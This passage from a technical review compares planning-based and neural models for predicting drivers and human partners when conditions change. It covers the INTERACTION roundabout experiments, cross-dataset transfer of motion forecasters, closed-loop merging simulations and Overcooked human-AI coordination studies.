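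Researchers usually score trajectory predictors by displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions, averaged over time or measured at the end. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that such scores often penalise valid alternatives. Suppose a driver passes two metres to the left of a traffic island's centre. A prediction that the driver would pass two metres to the right is four metres off, while a prediction that the driver would hit the centre of the island is only two metres off.

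Even a model given the exact rate of braking in the bolder town would score 0.66, the noise ceiling for this case, because it could not predict which drivers would brake. In laboratory data, where many people answer the same question, researchers can estimate the ceiling with what Liang calls a lookup table, which learns the best prediction for each question. Most data from outside the laboratory contain too few repetitions for this, so researchers use the error of a flexible algorithm instead. If that algorithm transfers badly or had too little data, the ceiling will look lower than it is.

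### Completeness and restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced a measure called completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). It is the share of the possible improvement over a naive baseline that a model achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

If the constant model in the earlier example is the baseline, the refitted structured model has a completeness of (3.00 − 1.06) / (3.00 − 1.00), or 97%. This figure applies only to the data set and measured features used to calculate it. If researchers start recording whether drivers are late for work, the best achievable error may fall, which would make the same model less complete even though its predictions are no worse.

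High completeness may mean that a theory has the right structure, or that it could have fitted almost any data. Only the first gives a reason to expect good predictions in new conditions. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang proposed a measure of restrictiveness to distinguish the two in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They generate random rules linking situations to responses, fit the theory to each one, and divide its average error by that of a baseline model. A score of 0 means that the theory can match any rule, and 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. According to Liang, a common version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two possible prizes, despite having just four parameters. It rules out more when lotteries have more prizes, so a good fit to those lotteries would be stronger evidence for the theory.

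Later work extends both measures. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) apply restrictiveness to procedures that nobody can write down as a set of rules, including language models. When valuing lotteries, a language model answering directly and an agent that runs code were almost equally complete, but the agent was much less restrictive. The original completeness measure uses a theory's best-fitting parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead uses the theory's full range of predictions, so a theory that also allows many bad predictions gets a lower score.

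These two measures don't show which model is better when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single number, the length of the shortest description of the data that a model allows. The description is shorter when the model fits well, but it includes a penalty for being able to fit many other data sets. Cueva simulated choices from expected utility theory and compared it with dual theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount but misjudge probabilities. Both have two parameters, yet the penalty was 5.12 for dual theory and 1.88 for expected utility. Description length identified expected utility as the source in 99% of simulations, compared with 68% for cross-validation and 48% for standard criteria that count parameters. Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to match two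 models for flexibility, and a win in cross-validation doesn't prove that a model has the right structure.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating the whole sequence

When a task involves a series of choices, researchers can test a model in two ways. In next-choice prediction, the model receives everything the person has done so far and predicts the next choice. In free-running simulation, it receives only the task and makes each choice based on its own earlier ones. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) call a model's ability to produce human-like data in such simulations *generative performance*.

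Namazova and colleagues use a two-option game to show that a model can predict a person's next choice well but simulate their behavior badly. For the first 50 trials, option 1 pays out 80% of the time and option 2 pays out 20% of the time, and then the odds swap. Suppose a player chooses option 1 until trial 55 and option 2 from then on. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, missing only the switch. But when the model generates its own choices, it picks one option and never leaves it, because it can't respond to rewards. They found a similar gap in Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments.

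Researchers judge a free-running simulation by comparing summary patterns in its choices with those in people's choices, such as how quickly they abandon an option that has stopped giving rewards. The simulation should not have to match one person's choices trial by trial, because even two copies of a perfect model would soon diverge if their choices involved chance.

Next-choice prediction is still useful for locating errors. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives a simulated customer the first part of a real sales conversation and compares its next message with the real customer's. Both respond to the same history, so earlier errors cannot explain a difference. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) uses both next-choice prediction and free simulation to test language models that must imitate players with known rules. Two of the models did well when given the true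 history at each step, which suggests that some of their errors in free simulation came from difficulty following the rule over many steps.

### The reward earned by a machine

If a machine will use the predictions, a researcher can let it act on them and add up its reward, for example progress made minus a penalty for collisions. Driving researchers call this closed-loop testing, while open-loop testing compares outputs with recordings. Closed-loop testing is the only kind of test here that includes induced shift. It also weights errors by their consequences, so a one-metre error counts more where two cars' paths cross than it does three lanes away.

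Which approach scores better can depend on the test. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that on an earlier driving benchmark, learned planners scored better in open-loop tests, while rule-based planners did well in closed-loop tests. These systems were choosing a car's own path, so this is only indirect evidence about models that predict people. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a finding from the self-driving company Waymo that open-loop error tracks closed-loop failures within one family of network designs, but not across different designs. Comparing an end-to-end predictor with a planning-based model always means comparing different designs, so open-loop scores are a risky substitute for closed-loop tests in that comparison.

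Closed-loop scores also depend on the rest of the driving system, since a very cautious car may avoid collisions even when its predictions are poor. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reduces this problem by making the car follow the model's most confident trajectory. It also replays the surrounding cars from recordings, which makes the test repeatable, but they can't react to the test car.

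### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both models the same inputs. If only the planner receives a driver's destination, its advantage may come from that information and not from planning. Sun and colleagues avoided this by giving both of their predictors the map and general route. The comparison also depends on whether the models can be fitted to data from the people being tested. Namazova and colleagues note that testing on new participants puts traditional cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each individual.

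Equal tuning is harder to define. Flexible algorithms have settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, that researchers normally choose by cross-validation within the training domain. Andrews and colleagues found that settings chosen this way transferred worse than the defaults, so they kept the defaults. With several training domains, researchers can choose the settings that work best when the model is trained on some of those domains and predicts the others. They should put the same effort into choosing the structured model's cost terms or equations, and make both choices without looking at the target data.

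The number of training domains can also favour one type of model. In three of the 44 participant groups, every lottery offered the same two prizes, so a flexible model trained on one of these groups can't learn how prizes affect people's answers, however much data the group provides. An economic theory already includes an assumption about that effect. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three domains at a time, the economic models' advantage shrank. A comparison based on one training domain is fair only if the model's eventual user will also have data from just one domain.

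The choice of which conditions to change may matter most. Testing on new lotteries favours a model that can extrapolate, while testing new participants on familiar lotteries allows a flexible model to reuse the answer it has memorised for each lottery. A fair comparison either includes both kinds of change or limits its conclusion to the one it tested. Some researchers deliberately look for a model's failures. Liang describes a study that trained an algorithm to find games in which a simple theory of play would predict badly, and then ran experiments on such games. This is a good way to discover what a theory lacks, but comparing the theory's error rate on those games with a rival's is unfair unless someone has searched just as hard for games that the rival predicts badly.

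## Which kind predicts road users better when the road changes?

In 2021, Sun and colleagues trained the network and the planner described earlier on the same traffic recordings, changed the conditions in three ways, and measured both models' errors. The planner was much more accurate after every change. They knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. But their network was small, and researchers have since trained far larger ones on far more driving.

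### Three changes of conditions

The recordings came from INTERACTION, a collection of real traffic filmed by drones in the USA, China, Germany and Bulgaria. Both models predicted the next 30 time steps of movement from the previous 10. The network followed the design of social LSTM, an earlier recurrent predictor.

In the first experiment, all 1,948 training snippets showed cars leaving a roundabout by the same exit, and the test included cars using every exit. In the second, the training set had 39,764 snippets covering all the exits on that map, and the test used other maps. In the third, Sun and colleagues trained on all the maps and added random errors to the observed positions at test time. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

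| Change | Network, familiar data | Planner, familiar data | Network, after the change | Planner, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 | 0.721 | 2.96 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.367 | 0.822 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Corrupted input | 0.356 | 0.819 | 7.09 | 1.04 |

On familiar data, the network was clearly better, with less than half the planner's error in the second and third experiments. After the changes, the network's error was 4.6 to 20 times as large as before, while the planner's rose by less than a third. The small rise in the planner's error suggests that the new roads were not much harder to predict in themselves.

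Even on familiar roads, the network had trouble with cars that were stopped or creeping forward at a stop sign or in a queue. Such moments were rare in the recordings, and the network predicted that the cars would drive on. The planner handled these cases easily because its cost function includes stop signs and collisions. On new exits, the network sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the one exit in its training data, or a path straight through an obstacle. On new maps, some of its predicted paths left the road.

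The planner's mistakes were milder. Apart from the wrong routes and unnatural movements described earlier, its main problem was that corrupted positions made it estimate a car's speed and heading incorrectly. In one case, it predicted that a car would go much more slowly than it did.

### Deciding when to switch

Since each model was better in different conditions, Sun and colleagues tried using the network by default and switching to the planner whenever the network was likely to be wrong. Those cases are hard to recognise without any data from the new conditions, so they tested four methods of doing it.

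The first was an ensemble of five networks with the same design and training data, but different starting weights and a different order of examples. If the final positions they predicted were too far apart, the system switched. The networks were meant to learn different rules and so disagree in unfamiliar situations, but they often agreed on the same wrong answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent led them all to similar rules.

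The second method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces fake driving histories and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The system switched when the discriminator classified a new history as fake. The method used only the cars' past movements because whole scenes are hard to generate. Many of the test histories looked much like those from training.

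Another approach was to train a classifier to recognise bad predictions from the situation and the network's predicted trajectory. Training predictions were labelled bad if their error was more than two standard deviations above the average. The classifier had no examples from the new conditions, but it could learn from some gross errors the network had made on familiar roads. These included trajectories that left the road or went past a stop sign, which look much the same anywhere. The classifier could still miss a wrong prediction that looked plausible.

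The last method was to watch the driver for a while and switch if the driver's movements were improbable under the network's prediction. Sun and colleagues tried this with 5 and with 30 steps of observation. These are the average errors, in metres, after each change:

| Method | New exits | New maps | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
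| Ensemble disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| GAN discriminator | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Classifier of bad predictions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

With the classifier, the combined system predicted better than either the network or the planner alone on new exits and new maps, so the network must still have been the better predictor for some cars there. With corrupted input, the combined system did no better than the planner alone. On familiar data, its error was within about 0.01 metres of the network's.

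On new exits, the ensemble and the classifier were almost equally good at identifying the network's failures (83% and 85% of decisions correct), but the ensemble system's average error was nearly twice as large. This can happen because a few missed failures with very large errors raise the average error a lot but barely change the share of decisions that are correct.

The version that watches the driver for 30 steps made no wrong decisions, but it could not be used in a car because the models only predict 30 steps ahead, and that period is over by the time it decides. Its prediction errors are best treated as the lowest that switching between these two models could achieve. The classifier's errors were within 0.16 metres of that limit in all three experiments.

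### How far the 2021 result can be trusted

Both models received a reference path that included the exit each car would take, so neither had to work out where the driver wanted to go, which is the hardest part of predicting a driver at a roundabout. The path probably helped the planner more than the network. The planner can't leave the path, so it started with the right exit, even if that exit was absent from the training data. The network had to learn from examples how to use the path. In the first experiment every example took the same exit, so training did not require it to use the exit information. Some of the planner's advantage in that experiment may therefore come from the way it was given the route.

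The 1,948 examples in that experiment are also very few for a neural network. The second experiment had 20 times as many, and the network's error still rose to 4.6 times its level in familiar conditions, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. But those examples all came from one map, which gave the network little chance to learn which features of a road matter in general.

The third experiment is the least representative. The added errors had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so they shifted all the observed positions by roughly the same amount, more like a badly aligned sensor than ordinary measurement noise. Carrying that offset forward would have added less than a metre to a predictor's error. The network's error grew by almost seven metres, which shows that it is fragile, but it had not been trained on corrupted examples. Data augmentation, or training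 on altered copies of the recordings, is an obvious remedy. Sun and colleagues accept that augmentation and better designs can always improve the network, but they doubt that this will eliminate the problem of rare events and new conditions.

### Current predictors on unfamiliar data

Learned models now dominate motion prediction. According to Wang and colleagues, most methods are still developed for a single domain and become much less accurate outside it. Researchers often measure this drop by training on one public data set and testing on another, which changes the roads, the drivers and the recording equipment at the same time. The usual score is also more lenient than the one Sun and colleagues used, because it counts only the closest of a model's six predictions for each car.

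Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, compared three recent networks in this way on two large driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their own model, EP, has 345,000 adjustable parameters and represents movements and roads as polynomials, smooth curves that a few numbers can describe. QCNet, a leading design with about 7.6 million parameters, works with sequences of individual points. After training on Waymo data, QCNet had the lower best-of-six error on further Waymo data, 0.344 metres against 0.359 for the better version of EP, but EP had the lower error on Argoverse 2, 0.611 metres against 0.695 for QCNet.

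This is the same pattern as in 2021, on a much smaller scale, but a different kind of structure helped. A polynomial builds in the assumption that cars move smoothly and includes nothing about what drivers want. QCNet may also have been at a disadvantage, because memory limits forced Yao and colleagues to restrict how many road users and map elements it could process.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on which data sets it is trained and tested on. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 data sets and tested it on all the others (552 pairs). They trained another network to summarise each traffic scene as 32 numbers, which made each data set a cloud of points, and calculated how well the training cloud covered the test cloud. Prediction error tended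 to be larger where coverage was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings). Simply comparing the data sets' average speeds gave a correlation of 0.62.

Waymo's data cover nuScenes, a smaller collection from the USA and Singapore, about 100 times better than nuScenes covers Waymo's. This is consistent with earlier studies, which found that predictors trained on Waymo's data do better on nuScenes than predictors trained on nuScenes do on Waymo's data. A company entering a new city could use coverage to estimate a network's accuracy in advance, but only once it has some recordings from that city.

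When its training data covers the new conditions poorly, a network can do worse than a trivial rule. *CAMNet* (2025) trained several networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on position messages broadcast by cars. The simple rule that every car keeps its current velocity gave more accurate predictions than any of the networks. After further training on the new data (fine-tuning), the paper's own network beat the rule but was still far less accurate than it had been on Argoverse 2.

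*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports an even larger failure. A network trained on American freeways had an average error of 4.12 metres over one second when tested on a Chinese expressway. The error probably came from how the network processed the new recordings or the geometry of the road, since unfamiliar driving habits can hardly account for it. Even if a driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for a car, a prediction of constant speed is wrong by only about 1.3 metres on average over the first second. Fine-tuning on about 730 vehicles from a different Chinese site cut the error to 0.87 metres, so even a modest amount of local data can remove much of the error.

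### Whether more data removes the problem

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks at Waymo on 541 million examples from 447,000 hours of driving. That is more than 13,000 times as many examples as in the larger of the two training sets whose size Sun and colleagues report. The training loss fell as a power law of the computation used, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by a similar proportion. Errors in the predicted trajectories fell as the loss fell. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need relatively more data because some kinds of driving are so rare.

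These results show the effect of adding more driving of the same kind, from one company's cars in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix. They don't measure performance in a city missing from the data. But a larger dataset also makes fewer situations unfamiliar. The Waymo recordings include construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles, any of which would have been a distribution shift for a network trained at one roundabout. More computation doesn't replace this variety. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that enlarging a motion model improved its accuracy when there was enough training data, though it too trained and tested on Waymo's recordings.

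Yao and colleagues report an apparent exception to the benefits of data. Their Waymo training set was more than twice the size of the one from Argoverse 2, yet the models trained on it lost more accuracy when they moved to the other data set. These are the errors of the better version of EP, in metres, when it makes a single prediction:

| Training data | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
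|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.821 | 1.464 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.139 | 1.161 |

The model trained on Waymo does 78% worse when tested on Argoverse 2, while the model trained on Argoverse 2 does slightly better when tested on Waymo. These comparisons, which run across the table's rows, reflect both the effect of transfer and the difficulty of the data sets, since Argoverse 2 is harder to predict even for a model trained on it. Transfer deterioration, defined earlier, isolates the first effect by comparing models on the same target data set, down the table's columns. The transferred model's error is 1.26 times that of the model trained on the target data for Argoverse 2, and 1.39 times for Waymo, so Waymo's larger training set transferred slightly better. Yao and colleagues suspect that their way of matching the two data sets made the Waymo task easier by moving some of the difficult manoeuvres into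 the part of the recording that the model receives as input.

### Building in the road and the car

A network can also have part of a planner's structure without modeling goals. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two constraints to an existing predictor, HPTR. An algorithm uses the map to find the left and right edges of the road in each direction a car may legally go. The network can only predict positions between those edges and accelerations within fixed limits. A final step combines these into a trajectory that a real car could drive.

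The original HPTR and a constrained version were tested on unfamiliar roads, made by bending the roads in 100 recorded scenes into new curves and ripples. The original left the road in 66% of its predictions, and the constrained version in 1%. This large reduction mostly confirms that the constraint works as designed, since a prediction can stay on the road and still be wrong about where the driver goes.

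Real U-turns are better evidence, because the training data contained none of the left-hand U-turns used in the test. The closest of HPTR's six predictions missed the car's final position by 20.2 metres on average, compared with 3.8 metres for the constrained model. A third version, with limits on the car's motion but no road edges, did worst, missing by 28 metres, so the benefit came from the road edges. Even the best model failed the benchmark's two-metre accuracy threshold on every U-turn.

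The constraints made predictions of ordinary driving slightly less accurate, raising the average best-of-six error from 0.88 to 0.95 metres. Part of this increase comes from noise in the recordings, since 29% of the recorded trajectories break the same physical limits and no constrained model could match them exactly. A more serious problem arises when drivers break the rules. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that people cross solid lines and turn from the wrong lane. A model that considers only legal directions can't predict an illegal turn, just as the planner in the 2021 study could not depart from a wrong route.

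Knowledge of how vehicles move may still help when combined with other changes to a model. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network around the bicycle model, a standard simplification of how speed and steering determine a vehicle's path. During training, they also replaced half of the network's internal map features with random numbers and penalised the network if this changed its prediction. This pushes the network to rely on the other half, which they hope will capture what roads in different cities have in common. In one experiment, they trained it on driving in Pittsburgh and tested it on recordings from Boston and Singapore, where it was more accurate than the competing models.

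### A planner against a current network

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison by measuring the errors of a large modern network and a planner on the same changed roads. Some later systems still switch between predictors but use a simpler fallback. Zong and colleagues' Adaptive Prediction Ensemble, for example, chooses between a learned predictor and a rule that cars keep a constant velocity. That rule can't follow a bend, so both predictions are poor when the network fails on an unfamiliar turn. A planner that follows the road would not have this weakness.

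The closest recent comparison is in *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Their model, also called GoIRL, divides the area around a car into a grid and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward for each cell. It then samples routes through the grid, favouring those with a high total reward, and a second network turns these into smooth trajectories. Pei and colleagues edited recorded scenes to make a stretch of open road undrivable, as a temporary barricade would. GoIRL's predictions changed to avoid the blocked area. DSP, a network trained directly on trajectories, did not adapt its predictions properly, although it also receives information about drivable areas.

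This fits the 2021 result, but the evidence consists only of pictures of selected scenes. Prediction error could not be measured because no driver ever encountered the imaginary barricades, so there is no true trajectory to compare with. GoIRL is also a very different kind of planner. Its reward is the output of a deep network rather than a weighted sum of a few listed features, so it might itself depend on misleading correlations.

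That flexibility seems to have removed most of the planner's disadvantage on familiar roads. In 2021 the planner's error on such roads was 1.4 to 2.3 times the network's. On the original Argoverse benchmark, the final position in GoIRL's best of six predictions was off by an average of 1.17 metres, compared with 1.22 for DSP and 1.07 for QCNet. Nobody seems to have tested GoIRL against QCNet on a blocked road.

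## What happens when a machine acts on the model's predictions?

Researchers tested all of those driving predictors on recordings, so no prediction could change what a driver did. When a self-driving car acts on its predictions, it changes what nearby drivers do. To choose a manoeuvre, the car's planner generates a candidate plan, uses the model to predict how those drivers would respond, scores the predicted outcome and tries other plans until it finds the best one. The car carries out the start of that plan, the drivers react, and the planner repeats the process.

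This loop causes induced shift when the car chooses a plan that human drivers avoid, such as edging into a gap they would not enter. The search also favours plans with good predicted outcomes, and some of those look good only because the model is wrong about them. A planner that compares thousands of plans can find such errors even if they are rare, so a low average error on recorded driving gives little protection against them.

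### A driver who might yield

Swamy and colleagues studied this loop in simulation, where they could control how the other driver made decisions. In the revised version of their study, a robot car must merge ahead of or behind that driver. It gets a higher reward for merging ahead, which it can do because the driver will slow down to avoid a collision. The driver plans by weighing penalties for being close to the robot car, being close to a lane edge, making little progress, accelerating or turning too hard, and leaving the road.

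The planning-based model of this driver has the same cost terms and planning method as the driver, so it only has to learn the weights. The other model is a neural network that predicts the driver's movements from the recent past and the robot's plan. The robot uses the same kind of planner with either model.

Both models first trained on a driver alone on the road and made very similar predictions, but the robot behaved differently with each. Its planner improves a plan through small changes, so it relies on how the predicted response changes with the plan. The network had trained only on a driver with nobody to react to, so its prediction hardly varied with the robot's plan. No plan seemed to make the driver slow down, so the robot waited and merged behind. The planning-based model penalizes the driver for collisions, so the driver's predicted actions depend on the robot's. If the robot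 moves ahead, slowing down becomes the driver's best option, so the robot could plan to merge ahead from the start.

The planning-based model avoided the network's failure partly by luck. Its training data showed a lone driver with no other car to avoid, but training happened to leave the collision cost with a weight above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting weight, and no interaction in the later data, the model would have failed as the network did.

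They then trained both models on recordings of the driver near a robot car moving at constant speed. This data is off-policy, meaning that the robot was not acting on the model being trained when the data was collected. In these recordings, the driver reacted only mildly. The planning-based model could extrapolate from mild reactions to strong ones because the same collision cost produces both. The network could not, and the robot using it kept merging behind the driver.

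### Why the robot's own data did not help

DAgger-style retraining on on-policy data, which the robot collects while acting on its current model, still did not teach the network that the driver would yield. The network initially predicted that the driver would not yield, so the robot waited and never tried the manoeuvre that would have exposed the error. While the robot waited, the driver went past without slowing, so the new data agreed with the prediction.

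Retraining of this kind makes a model accurate in the places the robot goes, but not in the places it would go with a better model. Swamy and colleagues also trained the network on an idealised data set, recorded while the robot planned with the driver's true decision process. These data included examples of the driver yielding, and with about ten times as much data, the network's robot earned as much reward as the one with the planning-based model. The network could therefore represent the driver's reaction but had lacked examples of it.

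Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true human decision process, so the robot can't plan with it. The robot would have to explore by attempting merges that its model predicts will go badly, which is risky on a public road, or learn from recordings of people who cut in on one another.

Swamy and colleagues also tried a robot with no model of the driver. It learned to drive directly through reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. It needed several orders of magnitude more data and still received less reward. This robot was at a disadvantage because it also had to learn how cars move, while the other robots were given this information from the start.

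### When a wrong prediction earns more

Those results come from a driver who matches the planning-based model exactly. The revised study also includes eight altered drivers who do not. Three are the drivers who have blind spots, plan only one step ahead or tend to panic. A fourth swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards their lane. A fifth minds a car in front more than one at the side, a sixth can accelerate and turn only half as hard, and a seventh dislikes having a car in their blind spot. The eighth is aggressive and tries to stay ahead of the robot.

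With little data, the robot earned more reward when it used the planning-based model. With more data, the network matched that model for most of the altered drivers but did not surpass it for any. The planning-based model helped even though its predictions were wrong, because some of its errors happened to compensate for the robot's planner looking only a short way ahead.

The aggressive driver is the clearest case. The planning-based model predicted that this driver would slow down much more than they did, so the planner underestimated the penalty for merging ahead, and the robot merged. Merging was a poor choice over the short period that the planner considered, but it left the robot better off later. In a hypothetical example, waiting scores −2 within this period and merging ahead scores −4, and afterwards the clear road is worth 10 to a robot in front and 5 to one behind. A robot with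 an accurate model waits and ends with 3, while one whose model wrongly scores the merge at −1 merges and ends with 6.

The planning-based model's success with the aggressive driver is therefore not evidence that it predicts aggressive drivers accurately, and a planner that looked further ahead might have succeeded without the error. In another task the same error could be disastrous, for example if the robot pulled out in front of a lorry that could not slow down. Researchers need to check the predictions separately to learn why a model did well in a closed-loop test.

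The same caution applies to the transfer test, in which models trained on the original driver were tested on altered drivers without retraining. The planning-based model generally transferred better, but on a task that rewards expecting other people to give way. Three of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging ahead easier, so a model that kept predicting that the driver would yield could score even higher than it had with the original driver. The driver who protects their blind spot and the one who swerves early behaved so much like the original that both models performed as well as before.

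### Why the two versions of the study disagree

The 2019 abstract reported that, with enough interaction data, "black box approaches eventually dominate", but the revised experiments did not show this. The table compares the two versions.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's task | Get past a driver directly ahead | Merge ahead of a driver or behind |
| Network trained on the robot's own driving | Nearly matched the planning-based model, with about 100 times as much data | Never learned that the driver would yield |
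| Altered drivers | Network overtook for three of seven | Network overtook for none of eight |

The change of task probably explains most of the disagreement. In the first version, the robot starts behind the driver and does best by pressing forward until the driver makes room. A robot that just drives forward soon gets close enough to provoke a strong reaction, so its own data include the examples needed to train the network. In the merging task, a robot that waits never collects examples of that reaction.

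The planning-based model's errors reduced the robot's reward in the first version, but in the merging task they pushed it towards the manoeuvre that earned more reward. In the first version, when the driver looked only one step ahead, the robot with the planning-based model made a full lane change to get past. The robot with the network earned more reward after about 500 samples, and by 2,500 it had learned to stay closer to its lane and force the driver aside. When the driver panicked and stopped, the robot with the planning-based model barely skirted the stationary car, while the robot with the network changed lanes and passed at full speed.

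Neither result is a general law. Even in the revised version, Swamy and colleagues expect a network to perform better on average once it has enough of the right kind of data. Both versions also rely on drivers the researchers invented.

### A game for two cooks

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether a machine needs a model of people to work well with them. They paired machines with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can.

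Programs can become excellent at competitive games through self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. An unexpected mistake by a human opponent benefits the program, but in a cooperative game the same mistake hurts both players. In a small example from the paper, a program aims for a shared reward of 8, but its partner makes a choice it did not predict and both receive 1.

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable two-player games between people in each of five kitchens. They used behaviour cloning to build one human model from half the games and a second from the other half. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cooperate with the first model, and used the second in place of a person in simulated tests. Agents that had trained only with themselves, or with a small population of similar agents, scored very well with their training partners but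 far worse with the second model. The agent trained with the first model scored much better with the second than those agents did.

Sixty people then each played with one of three agents. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant, and in some cases it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. But Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games, many of them with people who seemed more interested in provoking the agent than in cooking. When those games were included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), which weakens the evidence.

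The clones were crude and sometimes walked into an obstacle over and over, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in one place. In the two kitchens where the clone was a very poor model of people, training with it brought no clear benefit. Where the clone was better, the agents trained with it learned to be flexible. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the clone-trained agent could either lead or follow, while self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

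Some machines did poorly even with an almost correct model of their partner. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that searched for the best plan given its partner's predicted actions. It did well when it planned with the same clone it played with. When it planned with the first clone but played with the second, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from the clones to keep the search manageable, so nothing broke the loop.

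Real people can break such loops because they adapt. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn an agent's habits and keep out of its way, which the clones could not do. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people who played Overcooked with an AI partner also tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, although this did not change the team's score. A clone fitted to games between two people may have learned a different division of work. In that case, switching to an AI partner changes how people respond as well as the situations they meet.

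### A sturdier human model and a no sturdier partner

If clones fail in unfamiliar situations, a planning-based human model might be a better training partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. Their model lists the tasks that need doing, such as fetching an onion, chooses one and walks towards whatever it needs. Parameters control how far ahead it plans, whether it takes the other cook into account, how often it pauses and how often it takes a worse route. The researchers fitted these parameters to human games, and adjusted them by hand when they wanted a varied group of partners.

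Average scores can hide rare failures, so Knott and colleagues wrote tests for awkward situations in which the right response is obvious. In one, the other cook stands still, and the agent should take over their work. In another, the agent blocks a partner who is carrying soup, and should move aside. They first ran these tests on the human models themselves, in four new kitchens:

| Measure | Planning-based model | Clone |
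|---|---|---|
| Passed tests with unusual kitchen states | 81% | 21% |
| Passed tests with unusual partners | 74% | 45% |
| Passed tests that require memory of the partner's behaviour | 53% | 29% |
| Average reward with 20 simulated partners | 77.7 | 71.8 |

The average rewards are close, but the test results differ widely. These tests measure whether a model acts sensibly, which a real person might not do, so they do not show that the planning-based model predicts people more accurately.

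Agents trained with the planning-based model mostly did not benefit from its advantage. An agent trained with a single planning-based partner handled unusual kitchen states better than one trained with a clone, but on the other measures it was no better or worse. That improvement disappeared when both agents started their practice games from varied situations taken from human play. Training with many different clones helped, but training with many planning-based partners made no difference or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the variety among the planning-based partners made learning too hard. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

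The best average reward came from a mixture of ten clones and ten planning-based partners. The test favoured this mixture because the 20 simulated partners used for scoring were also half clones and half planning-based models. The gain also came entirely from one of the four kitchens. Knott and colleagues did not confirm the result with real players because people's behaviour varied so much in early trials that doing so would have required a huge sample.

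### Partners that learn without human data

Carroll and colleagues had raised another explanation for their result. A clone is more erratic than a self-play agent, so it may help by leading its partner into more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens.

Later work supports much of this explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately by self-play. They then trained ten more whose practice games could start from situations that arise when two different agents meet. Each agent still practised only with itself. These are the average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary agents had trouble with strangers:

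| Kitchen | Ordinary agent with itself | Ordinary agents with strangers | Agents with added situations, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. Their results support this most strongly in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the agents also became better at playing with themselves, and more than half of the original gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners remained. The unfamiliar partners in this experiment were other agents, and people may be harder to play with. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, scores with human partners were generally lower than scores between agents. Wider experience also has limits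 in principle. It was not enough in new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built, where one cook lacks information that the other has.

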